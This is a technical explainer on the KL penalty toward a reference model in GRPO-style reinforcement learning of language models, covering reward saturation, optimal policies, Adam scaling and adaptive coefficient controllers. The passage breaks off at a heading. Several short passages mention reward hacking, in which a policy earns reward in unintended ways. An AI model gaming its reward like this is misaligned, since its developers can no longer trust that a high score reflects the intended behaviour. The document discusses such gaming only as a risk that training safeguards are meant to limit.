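# The KL penalty toward the reference model after the task reward saturates

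## The KL penalty, the reference model and reward saturation

Many developers add a KL penalty to the training objective when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model produces responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. The penalty limits this change by lowering the objective as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the reference model, a frozen copy that developers usually make just before reinforcement learning begins. Late in a run, when the model answers nearly every training prompt correctly, the reward may no longer indicate how to change the weights, and the penalty's pull toward the reference model can become the main influence on them. Researchers disagree about whether this pull is useful.

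### Policy, reference model and divergence

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the language model.

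The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the log probability of a response under the policy minus its log probability under the reference model, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

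Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. Training moves the policy to 90% A and 10% B. KL(policy, reference) is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51 nats, and the gap grows as the policy becomes more certain. If the policy drops B altogether, KL(policy, reference) is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while KL(reference, policy) is infinite.

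The penalty is KL(policy ‖ reference), with the policy first. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, describes its effect as a punishment for putting probability where the reference would not. If the policy stops doing something that the reference did only rarely, this adds little to the penalty. For example, dropping a response that the reference gave 5% of the time adds about 0.05 nats.

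The full objective is the expected reward minus the priced divergence:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence, in units of reward. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, raising the probability of A from 50% to 90% increases the expected reward by 0.4. The penalty for this change is 0.037 at β = 0.1, which is well below the gain, but 0.74 at β = 2, which exceeds it. Because the policy starts out identical to the reference, the penalty is zero and has no effect until training changes the policy.

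### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained small recurrent networks on data to continue melodies or write molecules as strings of characters. They then wanted to improve the output with hand-written rewards, such as rules of music theory, without losing what the network had learned from the data. They used KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a prior policy. They kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network as the prior and maximised the reward divided by a constant $c$, minus the KL divergence from the copy. Multiplying through by $c$ gives the objective above, with $c$ in place of β.

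They used the KL penalty because they did not trust the reward. A few rules of music theory do not capture what makes a melody good, and a network that optimises only the rules can satisfy them and still sound bad. They also tried the simpler option of just adding the prior's log-probability to the reward, but the best policy for that objective always picks the highest-scoring token. The KL divergence also contains the policy's own log-probability, which rewards spreading probability over several options and so keeps the outputs varied.

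Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers picked the best of four continuations of a text, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Training then maximised the reward model's score minus β times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability for a continuation to the original model's. Averaged over the trained model's continuations, the subtracted term is the KL penalty.

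Ziegler and colleagues list several purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus. It also keeps the text coherent and on topic, which was necessary because the labelers judged only style. The purpose most relevant to later arguments is keeping the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. The reward model was trained on samples from the original language model. If the policy drifts far from that model, it produces text unlike anything the labelers compared, and a high score on such text may mean very little. In the style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β during training to meet a KL target of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, on continuations of about 24 tokens. In a test with an artificial sentiment reward, a larger KL led to higher reward but less natural text.

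### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

Much of the training that produces reasoning models uses no reward model. Instead, a rule or a program supplies a verifiable reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) distinguishes between comparing an answer with a known solution, running code against unit tests, and checking constraints such as a required format. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, the accuracy reward for mathematics problems is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns the reward in a way the designers did not intend.

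This removes a good part of the 2019 rationale, because an answer check does not become less valid as the policy drifts. A correct number is still correct even if the text before it is strange. The reward may still be exploitable, since the check covers only the answer. Mroueh cites an earlier finding that reward hacking occurred with verifiable constraints when the KL penalty was weak.

The usual algorithm for such rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round has four steps.

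1. For each prompt, the current policy produces a group of responses. The group had 64 members in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*.
2. The reward function scores each response, here with 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the response's advantage, and every token of the response receives the same value.
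4. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule removes any gain from pushing a token's probability much beyond its value at the time of sampling.

The clipping rule and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, so they are easy to confuse. Clipping limits the size of each step by comparing the policy with a very recent version of itself. With clipping alone, many small steps can still take the policy arbitrarily far from where it began. The KL penalty discourages this drift by comparing the policy with the reference, which may be thousands of steps old.

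The KL penalty can go in either the reward or the loss. Ziegler and colleagues put it in the reward, and later work with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, did so token by token. *DeepSeekMath* instead adds it directly to the loss to keep the advantages simple to compute. *DeepSeek-R1* does the same, partly because a penalty summed over the tokens of a response may implicitly punish length, and reasoning training tends to produce long responses. With the penalty in the loss, β weighs the divergence against a standardised advantage instead of the raw reward. GRPO also averages the divergence over the tokens of a response, whereas Ziegler and colleagues summed it. The β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* is therefore not on the same scale as the β of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for one of their summarisation tasks.

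### Reward saturation

Reward saturation is the state in which nearly every sampled response earns the full reward, so that the reward no longer tells responses apart. The third step of GRPO shows what happens then. Take groups of eight responses with rewards of 1 or 0:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
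| 6 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | (no wrong answer) |

Within a group, the push against the remaining wrong answer grows as correct answers become common. Mroueh derives the general rule that a wrong answer has the advantage $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ at a success rate $p$. Once all eight answers are correct, the signal drops abruptly to zero, because every reward equals the mean of 1. The standard deviation is also zero, which leaves the division undefined, so implementations either set the advantages to zero by convention or add a small constant to the denominator, which also makes all eight exactly zero.

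*ExTra* (2026) states as a lemma that when all answers in a group get the same reward (a zero-variance group), the reward-driven part of the objective is constant in the weights and its gradient is zero. If the objective has a KL penalty, only that term remains. This also applies when every answer is wrong, so hard prompts can have this effect as well as easy ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies such problems in MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, using 512 sampled responses from a small model, and notes that KL regularisation dominates the update on them.

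If each response to a prompt has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, about 43% of groups of eight responses are all correct. At 99%, the share is about 92%. Larger groups are less likely to be all correct. With 64 responses per prompt and the same 99%, the share is only about 53%. Prompts differ in difficulty, so the reward saturates on some prompts before others. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of prompts with perfect accuracy kept rising during training.

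All of this assumes that the penalty is in the loss. If it is in the reward instead, eight correct answers no longer have equal total rewards, because their log-ratios to the reference differ. Suppose the log-ratios run from 5 to 12 nats in steps of one and β is 0.001. The totals then run from 0.995 to 0.988, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these small differences into advantages from +1.53 to −1.53. The advantages would be the same at β = 0.1, since β cancels. So in a saturated group, even a tiny penalty in the reward produces a full-sized signal, and β no longer controls its strength.

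### Protection, hindrance or disturbance

Developers who keep the penalty usually describe it as protection. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, adds it to prevent degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs". An answer check tests for few of these problems, so a policy that has saturated its reward could in principle develop any of them without its reward falling. On this view, the penalty is most useful once the reward has saturated.

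Others see the penalty as a hindrance. *DAPO* omits it because a model that learns long reasoning must move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction "is not necessary". *LEEPS* (2026), a more recent recipe, sets β to zero and switches the penalty off in both places. Lambert reports that in a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version omitted it. None of this is quite evidence about saturation. The argument in *DAPO* concerns the phase when the model is still learning from the reward, and its recipe discards all-correct groups before the update.

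*ARES* (2025), a paper on reasoning over text and images, raises a third complaint. It argues that a penalty inside the reward adds a signal unrelated to the task to the comparison between responses, which increases the variance of the advantages. This objection applies only to putting the penalty in the reward, since *ARES* recommends the same penalty as a separate term in the loss.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference model. *DeepSeekMath* describes it as usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example responses. Such a model follows instructions, and if its developers also trained it to refuse harmful requests and then tested it, the penalty pulls the policy toward behaviour that somebody has examined. However, a model fine-tuned only on mathematics solutions has learned a format and little about safety. A raw pretrained model has learned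 to continue text from its training data. A pull toward it may preserve fluent language and general knowledge, as it did for Ziegler and colleagues, but the model has no trained refusals to preserve, and the pull can bring back habits that the developers wanted to train away.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero began reinforcement learning from a raw base model, while DeepSeek-R1 began from a version fine-tuned on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. Both runs used a β of 0.001, and in both DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. After the first replacement, the penalty pulled each model toward a partly trained checkpoint from its own reinforcement learning run instead of toward its starting model.

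## What the penalty does once the reward gradient vanishes

The exact optimum of the penalised objective has a simple formula when the reward is 1 or 0. At that optimum, a moderate penalty barely lowers the success rate. If a saturated run nevertheless gets worse at the task it was trained on, the cause is probably the training procedure, which samples only a few responses at a time and changes one set of weights for all prompts.

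### The best policy for a binary reward

Lambert derives the optimum in a few lines. Take a single prompt and define a new distribution over responses,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and putting the result into the objective cancels the reference model's log-probabilities and leaves

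$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference".

With a binary reward, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every success and 1 for every failure. If the reference succeeds with probability $p_{\text{ref}}$, the success rate $p^*$ at the optimum satisfies

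$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}.$$

In other words, the optimum has the reference's odds of success times $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the reference solves a prompt 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9:

| β | Factor on the odds | Success rate | Failures | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23.2% | 3 in 4 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94.3% | 1 in 17 | 1.96 |
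| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 1 in 2,400 | 2.30 |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | almost 100% | 1 in 8 billion | 2.30 |

As β rises, the penalty first limits success on prompts that the reference model almost never solves. If the reference succeeds once in a million tries, the optimal success rate is above 99.99% at β = 0.04 but only about 0.015% at β = 0.2. If the reference never succeeds, the optimal policy never does either, whatever the value of β.

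The formula has a second consequence, which matters more after saturation. Every success receives the same factor, so the successes keep the proportions they had under the reference:

$$\pi^*(y \mid \text{success}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid \text{success}).$$

If the reference's correct solutions use algebra three times as often as trial and error, the optimal policy's correct solutions do too. For small β, sampling from the reference until a response passes the check gives nearly the same distribution as the optimal policy, without any training. An ideal penalty therefore favours the reference's own mix of ways to succeed, without undoing what the policy learned from the task reward.

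### The price of success and the drift among successes

The KL divergence splits in the same way. For a policy with success rate $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\right] + p\,D_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,D_{\text{failure}}.$$

The bracket is the divergence that comes from succeeding more often than the reference, regardless of what the responses look like. $D_{\text{success}}$ is the KL divergence between the policy's successful responses and the reference's successful responses, and $D_{\text{failure}}$ is the same for failures. As $p$ approaches 1, the failure term disappears and the bracket becomes $\ln(1/p_{\text{ref}})$. For the prompt above, this is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which is the smallest divergence possible for a policy that always solves the prompt.

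Any KL divergence above 2.3 nats is drift among successful responses. Suppose half of the reference's correct solutions are short and half are long, and training has produced a policy that always succeeds and writes a long solution 99% of the time. The drift is then about 0.64 nats and the total about 2.94. At β = 0.04, restoring the even mix would reduce the penalty by 0.026 units of reward. Giving up all success above the reference's 10% would reduce it by another 0.092 but lower the task reward by 0.9, so only the first change would improve the full objective.

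All successful responses get the same reward. While the policy is still learning, training reinforces whichever successful responses happen to be sampled, so their relative proportions can drift by chance. Only the penalty systematically pulls those proportions back toward the reference model's. Whether this helps depends on what the drift consists of, for instance on whether some of the successes are reward hacks.

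Separating the divergence needed for success from drift also helps in reading a training log. Part of the KL at a plateau is needed for success, so a curve that levels off well above zero does not show that the penalty is too weak. If the reference solves half of the prompts 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, a policy that always solves every prompt has an average divergence of at least 2.65 nats. If the reference is reset to one that already succeeds 99% of the time, this minimum falls to 0.01 nats, and almost all of the divergence that builds up afterwards is drift.

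### Groups in which every response succeeds

The analysis so far concerns the full objective, which averages over every possible response, but GRPO estimates the reward term from only a few. A group of $G$ responses with success rate $p$ is all correct with probability $p^G$, and then the reward contributes no gradient. At $p = 0.99$ and $G = 8$, this probability is 92%, so a prompt comes up about 13 times, on average, before a group contains a failure. If training visits each prompt once per pass through the data, that takes about 13 passes, or about 125 at $p = 0.999$.

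Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a zero-variance group silent and estimate how common such groups are on Big-Math. This collection of 215,608 mathematics problems includes the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of eight, 44% of the groups would be silent, and with groups of 64, 17% would be. The model solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none, so no group size would have helped on these. These rates are for a fixed model, but in a simulated GRPO run on 6,000 artificial prompts, with starting difficulties taken from the same data, the silent share rose toward 100% as the prompts became easy.

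When a failure does appear, the reward's response is far from weak. Bay and Yearick prove that the update from a group with $k$ correct responses is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions in weight space that make the correct and the incorrect responses more likely. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation, so a single failure in a group of eight still gives 0.33, about two thirds of the largest possible value.

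The penalty keeps acting after the reward gradient vanishes because, as *ARES* points out, its gradient has no advantage factor when the penalty is in the loss. Part of this gradient restores the reference model's proportions among successful responses, which doesn't reduce accuracy. The rest moves probability back toward failures, because a lower success rate also lowers the divergence. Nothing opposes this shift until a failure is sampled. The expected result is a sawtooth pattern, in which the success rate falls slowly over many visits to a prompt and is then suddenly corrected.

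We can roughly estimate the depth of the sawtooth by adding a penalty to Bay and Yearick's simulation, in which each prompt has a single adjustable number, the log-odds of success. With $p = 0.99$, $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$, β = 0.04 and groups of eight, the exact gradient of the penalty lowers the log-odds by about 0.0027 per visit, in units of the learning rate, while a group with one failure raises them by 0.33. Over 13 visits, the penalty lowers the log-odds by about 0.035 and the reward raises them by roughly ten times as much. So with plain gradient steps and an exact penalty gradient, the decline is shallow, and a visible loss of accuracy would need an additional cause.

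### Mroueh's fixed point and the limit that group size sets

GRPO's division by the standard deviation shifts the balance further toward the reward. Mroueh works out by how much in an idealised setting. He assumes that each round of training finds the exact best policy for every prompt, and that the mean and standard deviation of the reward are the true ones and not estimates from a group. The success rate then follows a recursion:

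$$p_n = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(-\dfrac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the success rate after round $n$, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, this is the earlier optimum with β replaced by $\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The square root is small when $p$ is near 1, so the effective penalty shrinks as the policy approaches full success.

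A fixed point is a success rate that the recursion maps to itself. Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above $p_{\text{ref}}$, and observes that there can be several and that 1 is almost always one of them. For the 10% prompt at β = 1, the success rate rises from 10% to 76%, falls to 53% and settles at a fixed point of about 45%. A policy that began above 97% would rise to near-certainty, while one that began slightly below 97% would fall to 45%. So the success rate can fall under an exact penalty, but only if the penalty is very strong. For this prompt, the lower fixed point disappears once β drops below about 0.7. At β = 0.2, the first round already leaves only about one failure in two million, compared with one in 17 for the raw reward.

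Real groups are finite, which removes part of the amplification. In Mroueh's setting, GRPO's average push is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times that of the raw reward, where $p$ is the success rate. This factor is 10 at a success rate of 99% and 32 at 99.9%, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. A finite group with no failures produces no reward gradient, so the most extreme case that does has a single failure. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) uses rewards of +1 and −1 and finds that a correct response has an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^-$ and $n^+$ count the wrong and correct responses in the group. By the same rule, a single wrong response in a group of $G$ has an advantage of $-\sqrt{G-1}$, however rare failures are in general.

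Bay and Yearick's formula for the average update leads to the same limit. Near saturation, almost every group that is not silent has exactly one failure, and such a group turns up with probability of about $G(1-p)$. Multiplying by its factor of $\sqrt{G-1}/G$ gives an average push of $(1-p)\sqrt{G-1}$. The raw reward would push with about $1-p$. So the weight of the reward tends to $\sqrt{G-1}$:

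| Responses per group | Limit of the reward's weight near saturation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 3.9 |
| 64 | 7.9 |

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive both ends of this range for a prompt with two possible answers. With groups of two, the reward part of the objective is linear in the probability of the better answer, which leads to the same exponential form as using the raw reward. With very large groups, they obtain the division by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ that Mroueh uses.

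Near saturation, using a finite group therefore has the same effect as dividing β by $\sqrt{G-1}$. For the 10% prompt with β = 0.2 and groups of eight, the balance is at about one failure in 62,000. Failures are much rarer at this point than under the raw reward, but much more common than in Mroueh's limit. Either way, there is no reason to expect a large slide from the average forces at the coefficients that reasoning recipes use.

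Success rates in practice can be far from the fixed point, as Mroueh's own experiment shows. He trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for one pass with β = 0.1 and groups of 16. The average success rate on the 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. But at this β the recursion raises the odds of success by a factor of at least $e^{20}$, about 485 million, so the predicted fixed point is practically 1 for any question that the starting model solved even once in 50 attempts. On some of the questions he plotted, the success rate quickly reached 1, and on others it oscillated. Questions with no initial success hardly moved, as the theory predicts. Mroueh attributes the remaining gap to statistical and computational errors, and he proves that the success rate stays near the fixed point if the total of these errors is small. The errors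 in this run were evidently larger than that, partly because the test questions were not the ones he trained on.

### One set of weights for all prompts

The recursion treats each prompt as if it had its own policy. In a language model, the same weights produce the responses to every prompt, so an update that helps on one prompt also changes the responses to others.

Once the reward gradient vanishes on some prompts, the KL penalty on those prompts can hinder learning on the rest. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts in a batch are saturated and 10 are not. The 90 contribute only a pull toward the reference, while the 10 also contribute a reward gradient. If longer reasoning would help on the 10 hard prompts, and the model already reasons at greater length than the reference on the 90 easy ones, the penalty on the easy prompts pushes toward shorter reasoning and opposes the improvement on the hard ones.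 The pull from each easy prompt is small, but they all point the same way. The closed-form optimum avoids this conflict because it can assign long solutions to some prompts and short ones to others. A model with shared weights can learn this distinction too, but it takes training.

The penalty can also be useful because prompts share parameters. Reward updates on hard prompts may worsen the responses to easy ones. The reward on an easy prompt provides a gradient to correct this only when one of its groups contains a failure, whereas the penalty applies every time the prompt is sampled. If the damage is drift that leaves the answer correct, such as a change of language or style, the penalty is the only term that opposes it.

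Batch size determines whether the optimiser ever takes a step on the penalty alone. With eight responses per prompt and a 99% success rate on all prompts, a batch of one prompt has no reward gradient 92% of the time, and a batch of 32 prompts only 8% of the time. A batch of 512 almost always has a reward gradient, since about 40 of its groups contain a failure. Even at a 99.9% success rate, only about 2% of batches of 512 have none. In a large run, then, the penalty dominates on many prompts, but few if any whole updates come from the penalty alone. Small experiments can easily consist mostly of such updates, which is a reason to be cautious about applying their results to large runs.

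### Why a small β need not mean a small step

The estimates so far assume that a gradient half as large moves the weights half as far. Adam, the optimiser that most developers use for language models (usually in a variant called AdamW), does not work this way. For each weight it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and it changes the weight in proportion to

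$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the denominator above zero. If every gradient becomes a hundred times smaller, so do $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$, and the step stays the same.

Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for GRPO-style training. When β is zero and $\epsilon$ is negligible, multiplying all rewards by a constant does not change Adam's updates. They also explain that the scale does matter when the penalty is active, because larger rewards strengthen the reward gradient relative to the penalty gradient, and when the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ is no longer negligible. PyTorch sets $\epsilon$ to 10⁻⁸ by default, but some reinforcement learning code uses 10⁻⁵.

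Fontana and colleagues prove the invariance only for training without a KL penalty, so applying it to the penalty is an inference. In a long series of batches with no reward gradient, the whole gradient is β times the gradient of the KL divergence. Since β only scales this gradient, it cancels by the same algebra. A run with β = 0.001 would then move back toward the reference about as fast as a run with β = 0.04, even though its gradient is 40 times smaller. Lowering β would delay the point at which the penalty takes over, but would not make the return to the reference much slower after that.

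Several things limit the effect:

- The average $v$ remembers the earlier reward gradients. If the penalty's gradient is 1% as large as the reward's was, Adam's steps start out at about 1% of their usual size and grow as the memory fades. The two contributions to $v$ become equal after about 180 steps if $v$ keeps 95% of its value at each step, and after about 9,200 if it keeps 99.9%, PyTorch's default.
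- A single mixed group in the batch brings back a reward gradient and raises $v$ again. However, Adam treats each weight separately, so the penalty could still dominate on weights that the remaining reward gradients hardly touch.
- Only a consistent gradient yields full-sized steps in one direction. If the penalty's gradient on a weight is mostly sampling noise, $m$ stays small compared with $\sqrt{v}$, and the weight jitters more than it moves.

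Adam's running averages of past gradients also delay the policy's slide back toward the reference model at first. Fontana and colleagues study what happens when clipping suddenly removes the reward gradient. With typical settings, the first step afterwards is still about 92% of the previous size, and the fifth about 66%. The same decay should apply when a silent batch removes the gradient. All the steps after the gradient disappears add up to about 12 ordinary steps in the old direction, so during a short series of silent batches the policy may keep moving that way before the penalty reverses it.

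An easy way to test this inference would be to take a model that already solves every training prompt and continue training it with two very different values of β. Under plain gradient descent, the model should return toward the reference model at a speed proportional to β, but under Adam the two speeds should become similar once $v$ has adjusted.

### Filtering out the silent groups

Developers can avoid penalty-only updates by removing groups whose responses all received the same reward before computing the loss. *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling does this and replaces each discarded group with one that contains both correct and incorrect responses. The same filter works in a recipe with a KL penalty if it excludes the discarded groups from the whole loss, including the penalty term.

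Setting a silent group's advantages to zero leaves its KL penalty in the loss, as in the lemma from *ExTra*, so this does not filter out the group. If the penalty is instead part of the reward, the filter has to use the task reward alone, because a filter based on the total reward would let all-correct groups through.

For a prompt with a 99% success rate and groups of eight, the filter applies the penalty on about one visit in 13 instead of every visit, and always alongside a reward gradient. This should stop most of the slide toward failure. But filtering also removes the penalty from prompts where nothing else opposes drift among successful responses, so a developer who keeps the penalty mainly to limit that drift loses much of its benefit. Filtering can also require considerably more computation. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dynamic sampling had to draw 3.5 times as many samples,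 mostly for very easy and very hard prompts.

Another option is to keep the groups that have no reward gradient and give them one. Bay and Yearick mention a method that scores each response against a constant instead of the group's mean. A group whose responses are all correct then still reinforces them, so the KL penalty is no longer the only source of gradient.

### Two reported cases

*Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, describes a case where the penalty may have pulled a model away from a format it had learned. The user was training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a Mac, with four responses per prompt and a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen model. Separate rewards checked format and accuracy. The format reward rose quickly but stopped at an average of about 0.96, although supervised fine-tuning on examples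 had brought the same format to almost 100%. The user's theory was that when every response in a group has perfect format, the format reward gives no advantage, so the penalty pulls the model back toward a reference that did not use the format. The model would then quickly relearn the format once failures appeared, creating a "yoyo".

The mechanism is possible, since at a success rate of 96%, about 85% of groups of four have no format failure. However, if the format were the whole reward and the reference used it between 1% and 10% of the time, the reward and the penalty would balance on average at 96% only with a β of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The accuracy reward adds to the standard deviation and so weakens the format signal, which lowers the β needed. Adam's rescaling could also lower it. But there are more ordinary explanations,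 such as a length limit that cuts off some responses before the closing tag. The user offered the theory as a question about a small run and did not report a run with β = 0, which would have been the obvious test.

The full text of *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a chapter in Sebastian Raschka's textbook on building a reasoning model, describes a second case, in which the rewards collapsed to failure instead of saturating. According to Manning's summary of the same title, which could be read as describing saturation, the KL term can contribute to collapse when rewards vanish and the penalty becomes the main gradient signal. Raschka added a KL term with a coefficient of 0.02 to a GRPO run on mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from just above 15% to about 40% in the first 50 steps. Then the loss exploded, the responses grew longer, and around step 200 the rewards reached 0. With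 every response wrong, the advantages were zero and only the KL term was left. The model then produced random tokens, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

The run does confirm that when all the responses in a group get the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, only the penalty drives the update. The reference in this run was the starting model, which solved about 15% of the problems, so a penalty that pulled the policy back toward it should have restored readable text and some correct answers. However, Raschka's code averages the difference between the two models' log-probabilities over the sampled responses and differentiates that average directly. The reference's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the gradient, and each step only makes the sampled responses less likely, regardless of how likely the reference finds them. This fits Raschka's observation that the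 model drifted toward near-uniform token probabilities. The run therefore shows the effect of a faulty penalty gradient after training failed, and is little evidence of what an accurate one would do after training succeeded.

Raschka also tried a coefficient of 0.001 and found it too small to stabilise training. One would expect this from Adam's rescaling, but it is weak evidence for that explanation because the trouble began while the rewards were still above zero. Raschka suggests adding a small format reward so that the advantages do not all become zero. This can help while the format still varies, though the forum case shows how soon a format reward can also saturate. According to Manning's summary, further training is usually not useful once a run's average reward has reached 1.0, and stopping early may save time and compute.

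## How the coefficient is chosen

No formula gives the right β, so developers either decide how much divergence to allow and let β adjust, or set β directly by trying several values or copying one that worked elsewhere. They usually judge the result by how well the model learns, but the same choice can have quite different effects once the reward saturates.

### A target divergence and a feedback controller

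Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed a target for the divergence and let a controller adjust β:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}}\,(1 + 0.1\,e).$$

The error $e$ is the measured divergence minus the target, as a fraction of the target, limited to 20% in either direction. With a gain of 0.1, β therefore changes by at most 2% per update. Suppose the target is 6 nats and β starts at 0.1:

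| Update | Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | Error after clipping | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | +0.50 | +0.20 | 0.1020 |
| 2 | 6.6 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.1030 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0.1010 |

Doubling β takes about 35 updates at the maximum rate. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million continuations, in batches of 1,024 for the style tasks. Updating β once per batch gives about 1,950 updates, so β had time to settle even with a slow controller.

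With a verifiable reward, a controller can lower a saturated policy's success rate. If the reference model solves a prompt 10% of the time, a policy that always solves it has a divergence of at least 2.3 nats. With a target of 1 nat, the controller raises β for as long as the policy keeps succeeding. At 2% per update, β climbs from 0.001 to 0.3 in about 290 updates. For the raw 0/1 reward, the best policy with a divergence of 1 nat succeeds only 69% of the time, and the controller settles there, at a β of about 0.33.

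If the target is too high, the divergence stays below it and β shrinks by a factor of a thousand in about 340 updates. The penalty nearly disappears until the divergence rises to the target. Most developers probably mean the target as a ceiling, but the controller adjusts β to bring the divergence up to it.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with a learned reward model and an adaptive KL penalty whose coefficient β started at 0.05. The reward rose at first, then began to fall midway through training. The paper attributes the fall to the policy having moved far from the original model, which made the KL term grow until it dominated the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher divergence. Because the reward came from a model and had not saturated, the run supports only the part of the argument above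 that says a controller can make the penalty stronger than the reward.

More elaborate controllers react faster. *Pixelis* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, targets a KL divergence of 0.15 nats per token, with a range of 0.10 to 0.20. It uses a PID controller, which responds to the current error, the sum of past errors, and the latest change in the error. If the divergence stays at 0.25 nats per token for ten updates, the current error contributes 3% and the accumulated error 5%, so β grows by 8% per update. Past errors keep raising β for a while after the divergence returns to the target, so the controller caps the accumulated error. It also keeps β between 0.001 and 100. In a saturated run the upper limit hardly matters, because the best policy is practically the reference model at a β far below 100.

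Adaptive control has become less common. Lambert traces it to the original PPO, which doubled or halved β to keep the KL near a target, and notes that the developers of TRL, a widely used training library, deleted its adaptive controller in a rewrite. He describes current practice as a small constant β or, in many reasoning recipes, no KL term.

### Sweeps of reward against divergence

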